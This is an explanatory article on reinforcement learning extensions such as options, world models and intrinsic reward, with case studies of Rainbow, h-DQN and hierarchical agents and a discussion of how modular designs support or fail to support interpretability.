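# Modularity in reinforcement learning: combining standard extensions and what it does for transparency

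## Reinforcement learning, its common extensions and what transparency means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, but it is not shown the right answer. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that play video games and control robots and, more recently, to improve language models.

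Basic reinforcement learning works poorly when a task is long, reward is rare or experience is hard to collect. Researchers address these problems with extensions such as skills that run for many steps, learned predictors of what will happen next and rewards that the agent generates for itself. An agent with several extensions tends to consist of modules, each with its own inputs, outputs and job. As in other areas of engineering, people hope to see what one module does and repair it without taking the whole agent apart. Experiments have to test whether this is possible with learning agents, and the answer depends on what it means to understand an agent.

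### The basic loop

At each time step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and a new state s′. In a video game, the state might be what is on the screen, the action a joystick move, and the reward a change in the score. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. This setup is called a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

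What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value without looking ahead.

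It has to learn those values first. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, name Q-learning as probably the most used algorithm for the purpose. After every step the agent corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the return and its previous one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate.

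Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with an exit after C that pays 10. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first walk, the estimates for A and B stay at zero because the next cell's estimate is also zero. When the agent steps out of C, it receives 10, and the estimate for that step rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second walk, the step from B leads to C, which now has an estimate of 5, so the estimate for B becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. The estimate for A doesn't rise until the third walk.

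| Walks completed | Step from A | Step from B | Step from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a result, and one-step Q-learning does it slowly. In a corridor of a hundred cells, information about the reward at the exit would take a hundred walks to reach the start, assuming the agent found the exit at all. An agent also cannot keep a table of values when its states are screen images. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values.

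Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They shift the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the expected return, so that actions which turned out well become more probable. Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) together, and use the critic to judge the actor's choices. The difference matters a little for transparency, because a Q-learning agent gives an observer comparable estimates of expected reward for every action, while a policy network alone gives only probabilities.

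### Where the extensions attach

Options let an agent choose a skill that runs for several steps as well as a single move. Klissarov and colleagues define an option by three components: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy that picks the moves while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, a robot learns to grasp. The option may start when an object is near and ends when the robot holds it. In between, the grasping policy learns from an option reward that is separate from the task reward. A higher-level policy picks an option and picks again when that option ends.

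Q-learning works almost unchanged at this upper level. The discounted sum of rewards collected while the option ran replaces the single reward, and γᵏ replaces γ for an option that lasted k steps. In the corridor, choosing the option "walk to the exit" in cell A would yield a discounted reward of 8.1, and the option's estimated value would be 4.05 after one walk.

Feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1993, treats the two levels as a manager and a worker. The manager sets goals and rewards the worker for reaching them. It sees only an abstract version of the state, without the details that the worker handles. Such hierarchies have drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a robot with a fixed door-opening skill may fail at a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. An agent that must discover its own skills can also need more experience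 to find them than it would have needed to learn the task without them.

World models belong to the experience side, though the term has no agreed meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) proposes a very broad definition, a compressed model of how the physical world changes state. It also gives the narrower sense usual in reinforcement learning, a learned predictor of the consequences of actions, which the agent uses to improve its policy.

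Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, adds a model to the Q-learning loop with little other change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the procedure. After each real step, the agent makes its ordinary Q-learning update and uses the same transition to correct its model. It then draws K state-action pairs that it has met before, uses the model to predict the reward and next state for each, and applies the same update to these imagined steps. In the corridor, after one real walk, an imagined step from B followed by one from A would bring the estimate for A to 1.01, which took three real walks without the model.

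Dyna and Dreamer both use their models to simulate experience during learning, and Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined sequences. Neither looks ahead when choosing an action. MuZero also uses its model when acting, searching through possible futures before each move. That model is trained to predict the quantities the search uses, such as values, but not to reproduce the agent's observations. This matters for transparency because a person can look at the images that some world models predict, but may learn very little from a model that predicts only what a search needs.

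Small errors in a learned model also accumulate when it takes its own predictions as input, and a planner searching for high returns tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. The Physical Intelligence Team argues that keeping the model separate from the policy leaves engineers with a model that is "inspectable, swappable", and that they find it harder to tell a prediction error from a poor choice of action when a single process generates the predicted future and the action together, as in some recent robot systems. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how the systems are designed, not on a trial in which people looked for faults.

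Intrinsic reward changes the reward part of reinforcement learning. It comes from the agent itself, for instance for novelty or for reaching a goal of its own, whereas a designer supplies extrinsic reward for the task. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) compares a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting with a classmate who does it for the grade, which is an extrinsic reward. Intrinsic reward is useful when extrinsic reward is rare, as in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross rooms and pick up keys, and the score stays at zero through long sequences of correct moves. An agent that explores by occasional random moves almost never earns anything there, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers can add rewards for progress by hand, but Aubret and colleagues warn that this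 usually takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors.

A common form of intrinsic reward is based on prediction error. The agent predicts what will follow its action and receives a bonus based on the size of its error, which shrinks as the place becomes familiar. Intrinsic reward can overlap with the other extensions. In Plan2Explore, the world model supplies the intrinsic reward: the agent has several predictors and plans how to reach states where they disagree. The reward a worker receives for reaching its manager's goal is also intrinsic, since it arises inside the agent. These overlaps make it easy to think of combinations, although hierarchical agents rarely integrate all the known mechanisms.

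### What counts as a module

People who praise modularity in reinforcement learning may mean any of three different things. The first is a property of code. A software library is modular if programmers can call a function without knowing how it works inside, and can replace or debug it without disturbing the rest. Klissarov and colleagues use the programming library PyTorch to explain the appeal of reusable skills. But modular code need not produce a modular agent. A researcher can write a training program with separate, interchangeable files for the network, the memory of past transitions and the learning rule, and the resulting agent can still be a single network, trained end to end, with one set of weights producing all its behaviour.

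Modularity can also be a property of the agent's design. *Modular Deep Learning* (Ruder, Vulić and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. According to the paper, a modular network needs modules that engineers can update locally, a routing function that selects among them and a way to combine the active modules' outputs. Options fit this scheme well, with the higher-level policy as the routing function.

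Ordinary networks can also develop specialised groups of neurons that nobody designed, which respond together to particular features. Training on several tasks at once seems to favour this. However, the evidence that Ruder and colleagues collect is mixed. Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that networks tend not to reuse a given sub-network for similar sub-tasks, or to combine it with others for more complex ones. A group that no other part of the network reuses is a poor module. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, accordingly distinguish structural modularity, meaning dense connections within a group and sparse ones between groups, from functional modularity, meaning that a group does a specialised job with some independence.

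The modules in an agent's design may not match the functions it learns. A hierarchical algorithm may train one undivided network in which the skills exist only implicitly, as Klissarov and colleagues note. Conversely, a component labelled "planner" in a diagram may not have learned to plan, since the label records only what its designer intended. The comparison with software also tends to hide the fact that a skill could be perfectly reusable and still be a black box. Programmers value modules because they can use them without looking inside.

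### Interpretability and explainability

*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports that some authors treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing, while others treat explanation as one kind of interpretability. Soligo and colleagues adopt a more useful convention, in which interpretability is the extent to which people can examine and understand a model's inner workings. Explainability concerns the model's behaviour as seen from outside, usually through an account, constructed after training, of how outputs depend on inputs. Transparency in the broad sense includes both, along with the ability to predict what the agent will do.

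In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides the inner kind of transparency into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to its output in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. No family of models has these properties automatically. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

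A small policy makes the two properties concrete. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out of it. The policy takes the car's position p and velocity v, computes three scores and chooses the action with the highest:

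- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Anyone with a pocket calculator can simulate the policy. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, with the car rolling right at v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, and the car pushes right. If it rolls left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it pushes left. So the policy pushes roughly the way the car is already moving, which builds up a swing. This description is more useful than the arithmetic, but reaching it also requires inputs with plain meanings and some thought about what the large weights on velocity do.

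A reinforcement learning agent is harder to interpret than a program that labels photographs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives three reasons: actions have long-term consequences, states and actions depend on each other, and the agent gathers its own data by exploring. A person can follow each choice and still miss what the sequence will lead to. A hierarchy might help, since a subgoal such as "reach the stairs" is easier to follow than a list of joint forces. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) lists hierarchical policies under "inherently understandable", and 12 of the 20 works he lists there focus on interpretability. But he also observes that researchers developed these policies for performance. A policy's form is a reason to look for transparency, but it doesn't prove that the policy is transparent.

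### Three tests

Lipton asks that every claim of interpretability state the specific definition it uses. Whether a modular agent has been shown to be interpretable depends mostly on three questions.

Researchers have tried to measure directly whether a person can read the part. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range. Because studies with people are expensive, Kohler and colleagues instead measure how long a policy takes to compute an action and how many bytes it occupies once they have rewritten it as plain step-by-step code. They found no class of policy that had the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task. Their measurements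 reflect the effort of reading a policy, but not whether the reader can then describe it in terms like "it pushes the way it is moving".

One test of the reading is whether it helps people predict behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes this in its definition of interpretability, whose final purpose is to let people, experts or not, predict what a model will do. Someone who had only watched the car for a minute might guess its next push quite well, so a fair test compares people who have the reading with people who have only watched, preferably in situations that neither group has seen.

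The most demanding of the three tests is whether changing the part changes behaviour in the way the reading implies, because a description can fit behaviour without reporting its cause. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose the actions and a second, trained on explanations that human players had given, put the strategy into words. The words could be plausible and still have nothing to do with why the agent acted, whereas a faithful explanation reports what caused the behaviour. The same doubt applies to a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal activity, because it may find information that the network never uses.

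An intervention addresses the doubt by changing the part and observing the result. If the car's velocity input is held at zero, the scores at p = −0.5 become 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44 whichever way the car is rolling. At that position the policy then always pushes to the right, and the rocking should stop, as the reading implies. With a manager and a worker, one would replace the manager's goal and check whether the worker goes to the new place. Soligo and colleagues do something comparable inside a network, editing weights before the agent runs to check what a group of neurons does.

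A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Setting the velocity to zero gives the small driving policy an ordinary input. In a large network, however, the new value may be one that the rest of the network never received in training. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause may be the intervention itself as easily as a wrong interpretation of the network.

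## Rainbow: six extensions in one Atari agent

By 2017 researchers had published many extensions to DQN, the network that learns Q-values from screen images, and had tested most of them alone or in pairs. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six of them in a single agent and trained it on 57 Atari games. They also trained six versions that each lacked one extension. This design is well suited to testing whether the benefits of the extensions add up, because all six modify the same algorithm and every version is trained on the same games.

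### DQN and its faults

DQN takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It stores its last million transitions in a replay memory and trains on random batches of 32, so that a run of nearly identical frames doesn't dominate an update. The target for each update is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as in the corridor, but the Q-values of the next state come from a target network, which is a frozen copy of the main network. The agent refreshes this copy only at intervals, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

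The maximum in that formula causes the first fault. Suppose three actions are all worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4, 5 and 6. The maximum is 6, so the target is too high, and the error spreads to earlier states. Double Q-learning picks the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network, so an overestimate in one network is less likely to reach the target.

Random batches also waste updates on transitions the network already predicts well. Prioritised replay draws a transition more often if the last prediction for it was badly wrong. Multi-step returns speed up credit assignment by adding up several real rewards before using an estimate. In the three-cell corridor, a three-step return from A includes the reward at the exit, so the estimate for A rises to 4.05 on the first walk instead of staying at zero.

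Duelling networks start from the observation that a state may be good or bad almost regardless of the next move. After some shared layers the network divides into two streams, one for the value V of the state and one for the advantage A of each action, and recombines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, ·)

What the agent learns about the state then applies to all its actions at once.

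A Q-value is an average, so a guaranteed return of 5 has the same Q-value as an even chance of 0 or 10. A distributional network instead predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. Noisy networks explore by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of making occasional random moves. Training adjusts the size of the noise, and the agent can learn to ignore it sooner in some states than in others.

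### Fitting them together

Most of the work of combination came from the distributional network, because the other extensions expected a single number where it supplies 51 probabilities. Hessel and colleagues rebuilt the target as follows, with z₁ to z₅₁ for the possible returns, p for the current network's probabilities and p̄ for the target network's:

- Multi-step return: R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ
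- Action chosen by the current network: a* = the action a with the highest Σ zᵢ pᵢ(sₙ, a)
- Target distribution: the return R + γⁿzᵢ with probability p̄ᵢ(sₙ, a*), for every i

Rainbow uses n = 3 and γ = 0.99. If the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, then R is 0.98, and a possible return of 4.0 three steps later becomes 0.98 + 0.97 × 4.0 = 4.86. The network's nearest outputs are for 4.8 and 5.2, so the algorithm gives about 85% of that return's probability to 4.8 and the rest to 5.2. It then trains the network to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution lies from the target.

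Prioritised replay originally ranked transitions by the error in a single Q-value, but Rainbow ranks them by this divergence. Hessel and colleagues suggest that the new ranking may handle chance events better, since the divergence can keep falling even when the outcome remains random. Ivanov (2019) explains in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the agent draws fresh noise for the noisy layers on each pass through either network, which keeps the choice of an action independent of its valuation.

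The duelling streams were the most awkward extension to fit. In Rainbow, the value stream produces 51 scores, one for each possible return, and the advantage stream produces 51 for each action. The network adds the two streams' scores for each return, then turns the results into probabilities. Ivanov calls this the "most questionable" element of Rainbow, because the formula has little intuition behind it and subtracts an average where theory would justify a maximum.

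### Scores and ablations

Every game used the same settings and 200 million frames of play. Hessel and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human expert, and compared medians because a few games, such as *Atlantis*, dominate the mean. They tested the trained agents both on games that began with up to 30 idle moves, as in training, and on games that began from positions human experts had reached.

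| Agent | Median, idle starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 117% | 110% |
| DQN with noisy layers | 118% | 102% |
| Double Q-learning and prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double Q-learning and duelling streams | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor, and passed the best of the other agents within 44 million frames. It also improved on games that the earlier agents played poorly. Its median score was lower when games started from points in human play, which suggests that part of its skill depended on situations reached through its own play.

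Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns reduced performance the most. The full agent beat each of these reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional values had the next largest effect, although it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, and the later loss was mainly in games near or above human level. Removing noisy layers lowered the median score, with large losses in several games and small gains in others. Removing the duelling streams made no significant difference overall. Removing double Q-learning changed the median only a little, helping in some games and hurting in others.

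Double Q-learning had raised DQN's median from 79% to 117%, but it contributed little to Rainbow. Although the agent clips every reward to between −1 and 1, actual returns were often above 10, the highest value its distribution can represent, so Rainbow underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit had already countered the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to prevent, and they expect double Q-learning to matter more if the range is widened. If they are right, the distributional extension had unintentionally corrected part of the same problem.

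Hessel and colleagues conclude that all but one of the components brought clear benefits, which seems generous given the small effect of double Q-learning. Removing one extension at a time also tests only seven of the 64 combinations that six extensions allow. If two extensions can stand in for each other, both will look unnecessary, and a designer who then drops both may lose performance.

### Other tasks and later agents

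Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate in *Revisiting Rainbow* that the original experiments took about 34,200 GPU hours, not counting tuning. They repeated the tests of adding each extension to DQN and removing each from Rainbow on four small control tasks, with 100 runs each, and on five miniature Atari games, with ten runs each. The full combination was again the best choice overall. But distributional values, which had been valuable on Atari, sometimes lowered performance, whether added to DQN or included in Rainbow.

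Obando-Ceron and Castro also changed DQN's loss function, the formula that turns prediction errors into weight updates. Plain squared error did much better than the usual choice on all the small tasks, and DQN with squared error sometimes outperformed the full Rainbow agent. An ablation of the six named extensions could not have shown this, because the loss function was not one of them.

The same procedure gave a weaker result on electricity grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes what it calls a Rainbow agent for a small simulated grid. This agent shares only the procedure with the Atari agent. It learns by PPO, a policy-gradient method, and combines the settings that did best in separate experiments, such as which measurements the agent sees and how heavily loaded a line must be before the agent acts.

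The combined agent completed 94.0% of its episodes, compared with 78.6% for the baseline. Changing the measurements alone raised the baseline to 92.8%, and four of the six ablated versions beat the full combination. The best result, 97.8%, came from restoring the original measurements in the combined agent, so the change helped greatly by itself but hurt when combined with the others. On a harder version, in which an opponent attacks power lines, the full combination survived longest, for 8.6% of the steps compared with 7.7% to 8.4% for its ablations. It did not outperform a simple greedy controller on either version.

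*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more changes to Rainbow and reached an average of 7.4 times the human level over the middle half of the games' scores, against 1.9 for Rainbow. Training took under 12 hours on a desktop computer. The largest contribution came from a deeper image-processing network, an ordinary engineering change to a part that Rainbow had held fixed. Two other changes, running parallel copies of the game and adding a pooling layer that shrinks the network, lowered the score slightly but greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

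Clark and colleagues dropped double Q-learning because their update rule no longer takes a maximum over the next actions. The method could still help agents that do take this maximum. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), a fuller form of it outperformed the usual one across 57 games.

On the same scale, two agents that use much more computation reach 9.6: MEME, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which has one. Games that need long exploration remain hard. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested their agent Wayfarer on ten such games, where it beat Rainbow and roughly equalled DreamerV3. Its median score was 69% of human level, and no agent in the comparison scored above zero in *Pitfall!*.

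General-purpose models have not replaced these specialists. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), on 30-second stretches of Atari games. The games paused while the model chose its moves. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

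### What is left to inspect

Rainbow's ablations test a training method. To learn what prioritised replay contributed, Hessel and colleagues had to train a new agent without it. An intervention changes an agent that has already been trained. This is impossible for three of Rainbow's six extensions, because double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step returns govern how the weights change during training, and no part of the trained network corresponds to them.

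The distributional outputs give an observer a histogram of possible returns for each action, which could distinguish a safe move from a gamble. But the histogram would be badly misleading as a forecast of the score. It describes clipped rewards, so a 10-point target and a 500-point target count the same, and it stops at 10 even though the actual return is often higher.

The duelling streams look more like modules, since each has its own outputs and a name that describes its job. But they learn from one shared loss, unlike the parts of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which trains separate learners for separate rewards. In a plain duelling network, the value stream produces a meaningful number, the average Q-value of the state. Rainbow's combination of extensions makes this stream harder to interpret, because it now produces 51 raw scores that have meaning only after the network adds the advantage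 scores and converts the sums into probabilities.

Changes to the learning rule can still affect how easy an agent's behaviour is to follow. In the shooting game *Phoenix*, Clark and colleagues measured the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. The gap was 0.282 in their full agent and 0.055 without one of the new update rules. The agent with the smaller gap also changed its preferred action more often, on 48% of steps instead of 37%. A clear preference is easier to follow than a near tie, though it doesn't explain why the agent prefers that action.

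Wayfarer combines modules as well as learning rules. Its main network uses Rainbow's components, with a newer form of distributional values, to choose among joystick moves and options. A second network learns the options, and a third learns slowly changing features of the agent's situation, which supply the intrinsic rewards for learning the options. Each network processes the screen separately. In an ablation at 100 million frames, the median score was 2.5 times as high with the options as without them.

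Lintunen and Machado could also run one option by itself and watch what it did, which Rainbow does not allow. In *Private Eye*, a single option took the detective through streets and passages to a gun that would otherwise take about 600 correct moves to reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they examined options from a point in training when the agent had seen only the first room. An option that moved right and climbed down ladders in that room did the same in a room the agent had never entered. This comes close to the test of predicting behaviour in new situations, but the researchers selected the examples, call such evidence anecdotal, and did not ask other people to make predictions.

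The options also matter less as the agent improves. In a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the main network relied on them soon after the agent entered a new room and switched to single joystick moves as the room became familiar. Watching the options therefore reveals more about how Wayfarer explores than about its play after practice, which depends increasingly on the Q-values of one large network.

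## h-DQN: hierarchy combined with intrinsic reward

Wayfarer learned its options without names, so Lintunen and Machado had to watch the options to find out what they did. Designers can avoid this by tying each option to an event or object that people already recognise. Singh, Barto and Chentanez did so in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where an agent in a simulated playroom built options from events it had failed to predict.

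The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. It moves them among a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. The researchers built in a list of salient events, namely changes in light and sound. When one of these happens for the first time, the agent creates an option for causing it again and a model that predicts what the option will achieve. Each occurrence then earns an intrinsic reward:

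r = τ [1 − P(event | s)]

P is the model's estimate of the probability that the event will follow from state s, and τ is a constant. If τ is 1, turning on the light gives a reward of 0.8 when P is 0.2, but only 0.1 once P reaches 0.9. The agent therefore repeats a new skill until its outcome becomes predictable, then moves on to others.

The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. Making it cry out takes 14 basic actions, because the agent must turn the light on to find the right block and then turn it off. The agent learned the light options early and used them inside the option for the monkey, as Singh and colleagues confirmed by inspecting the learned policies. When they gave an extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry, an agent that also had intrinsic rewards learned the task much faster than one without them. Each option's purpose is clear from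 the event that ends it, although a person still has to examine the policy to see how the option reaches that event.

### Two networks with separate rewards

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) combines options and intrinsic reward in h-DQN, an agent that learns from screen images. It has two deep Q-networks, a manager and a worker, which the paper calls the meta-controller and the controller. The manager picks a goal, and the worker chooses joystick moves until it reaches the goal or the game ends. An internal critic gives the worker a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

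With r for the critic's reward, f for the game's reward and g for the goal, the two value functions are:

- Worker: Q₁(s, a; g) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g) ]
- Manager: Q₂(s, g) = expected value of [ f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N + γ max Q₂(s_N, g′) ]

The maximum is over moves for the worker and over goals for the manager. N is the number of steps the worker took. The worker's formula is ordinary Q-learning with the goal as an extra input. The manager's resembles the update for options, except that it applies γ once per goal, however many steps the goal took. In one-step Q-learning with γ at 0.99, a reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its value. If the agent earns that reward on completing its second goal, it keeps 99% of its value in the manager's update.

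In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the manager estimates the value of each possible goal from the last four frames and picks the one with the highest value. Suppose this is the key. The agent adds a mask marking the key's location to the frames, and the worker uses all five images to steer the explorer down the ladders and across to the left. At every step, the critic compares the positions of the explorer and the key, and gives a reward of 1 if the explorer has touched the key and 0 otherwise. The worker stores each step and its reward in its replay memory.

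The game also awards 100 points for the key. The manager now stores one transition for the whole trip, from the screen where it chose the key to the screen where the explorer has it, with a reward of 100. It then picks another goal, such as the door at the top right, which is worth 300 points.

A manager can't learn which goals are valuable while its worker fails at all of them. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained the worker on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. The worker also explores at a different rate for each goal. In the published version of the paper, random moves drop to 10% of its actions for any goal it reaches more than 90% of the time.

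### A row of six states and one Atari game

The first experiment used the same two levels without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state. Moving left always works, while moving right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends when the agent reaches the first state, with a reward of 1 if it has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise.

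Ordinary Q-learning went straight to the end and averaged a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical agent, with every state as a possible goal, averaged 0.13 over ten runs. An agent that always tried to move right would reach the sixth state in one in five episodes, so the best possible average is about 0.21.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, h-DQN learned to earn about 400 points per episode, the value of the key and a door. DQN scored 0, and Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines in parallel, averaged 4.16. The comparison doesn't show which addition produced this large improvement, because the other agents had no manager, no reward for reaching goals and no information about where objects were. A single network with a bonus for touching each object would have been a useful control.

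The goals make a game easy to follow. Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate one test run in which the manager chose the key, but the explorer ran into a skull and died. The manager then chose the bottom-right ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the worker reached all three. The first attempt failed because the worker carried out a sensible choice badly, so an engineer would know which network to train further. With plain DQN, an observer would have seen only that the explorer died.

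### What the designers supplied

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a custom object detector for the game, which gave the manager a short list of goals: two doors, three ladders and the key. They also defined every goal as "the explorer reaches this object" and wrote the critic's test for it. The agent learned which objects were worth reaching, in what order, and how to get to them.

People can read the goals because of this handwork. The manager can choose only things that already have names, so a mask over the key means "go to the key" without further interpretation. Agents that learn their goals from pixels, such as Director, don't start with named goals, and the OaK proposal would also have an agent create its own options. Kulkarni and colleagues list automatic object discovery among the ingredients still missing for the full game.

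A fixed list of goals also limits how much detail the displayed goal can give. If the worker learns to wait for the skull to pass, the displayed goal is still "key". *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) tested how the choice of list affects learning in small dungeon games, using an agent whose options each have a reward set in advance. Adding duplicates of useful options made no significant difference, but adding two irrelevant options slowed learning.

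The published success rates are not a clean test of whether the goal controls the worker. Random goals in the first phase of training come close to an intervention, because they were not chosen to suit the worker. But the published rates come from the later phase, when the manager increasingly picked goals that the worker could reach. Moving the mask to another object in the trained agent would be a cleaner test.

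### Separate goals in a shared network

h-DQN uses one worker network for all its goals. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) compared this arrangement with separate networks on a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on another. Colas and colleagues call each of these tasks a module, meaning a set of goals with its own reward function, so their modules are parts of the overall task rather than parts of the network.

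The shared network received the state, a label for the kind of goal and the target position. In the alternative design, each kind of goal had its own expert network, and the experts shared their experience. The shared network learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, while the experts took about 450,000. Colas and colleagues suggest that features learned for one kind of goal helped with similar ones. An agent can therefore divide a task into goals without using a separate network for each kind, and a person can read the current goal in either design.

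The disadvantage is forgetting, because training on one skill changes weights that another skill uses. CURIOUS counters this with a form of intrinsic motivation. The agent tests itself in about a tenth of its episodes, then mostly practises the kinds of goals where its success rate is changing fastest, up or down. In one run, its success at picking and placing fell after about 80,000 episodes, and the agent went back to practising that skill.

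In another test, the researchers shifted the perceived position of one cube. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for a version that practised at random. An engineer could tell from the success rates which skill had failed, but retraining it would put the other skills at risk, which separate networks would avoid.

### How much of the benefit is exploration

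Hierarchical agents may do well for reasons that have little to do with dividing decisions between two levels. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues examined this using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, pushes an obstacle aside or pushes a block to a target. Their main hierarchical agent was HIRO. Every ten steps, its manager sets a position for the robot to reach, and its worker earns more reward the closer the robot gets. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress, even with the multi-step returns that helped Rainbow.

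To separate the hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained a non-hierarchical "shadow" agent beside HIRO and drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience. With three-step returns, the shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the plain maze, so the hierarchy added little once the agent had good experience to learn from.

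They then tried to produce good experience without a hierarchy. Explore & Exploit uses two ordinary agents, one that learns the task and one that learns to reach random positions, and switches between them at random every few steps. Switching Ensemble switches in the same way among five agents that all learn the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when the robot had to clear an obstacle.

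Nachum and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks to exploration. Their evidence is strong for agents like HIRO, but they tested only managers that decide at fixed intervals, and they did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. HIRO also performed worse when they merged its manager and worker into one network with two sets of outputs. This need not conflict with CURIOUS, where the shared network learned several similar skills, because a manager and a worker have different jobs and may gain less from sharing.

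The shadow agent matters for transparency because it performs about as well as HIRO but has no goals that people can read. If a hierarchy is useful mainly for gathering experience, a designer who cares only about the score can discard it after training. The case for keeping it then depends on what it lets people see or correct.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) supports the exploration account in a much larger setting. Agents were trained for 40 billion steps on *NetHack*, a long and difficult dungeon game. The hierarchical agent's manager sets weights on five rewards: uncovering the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. This agent outperformed one without a hierarchy and was the only one to visit both early branches of the dungeon often.

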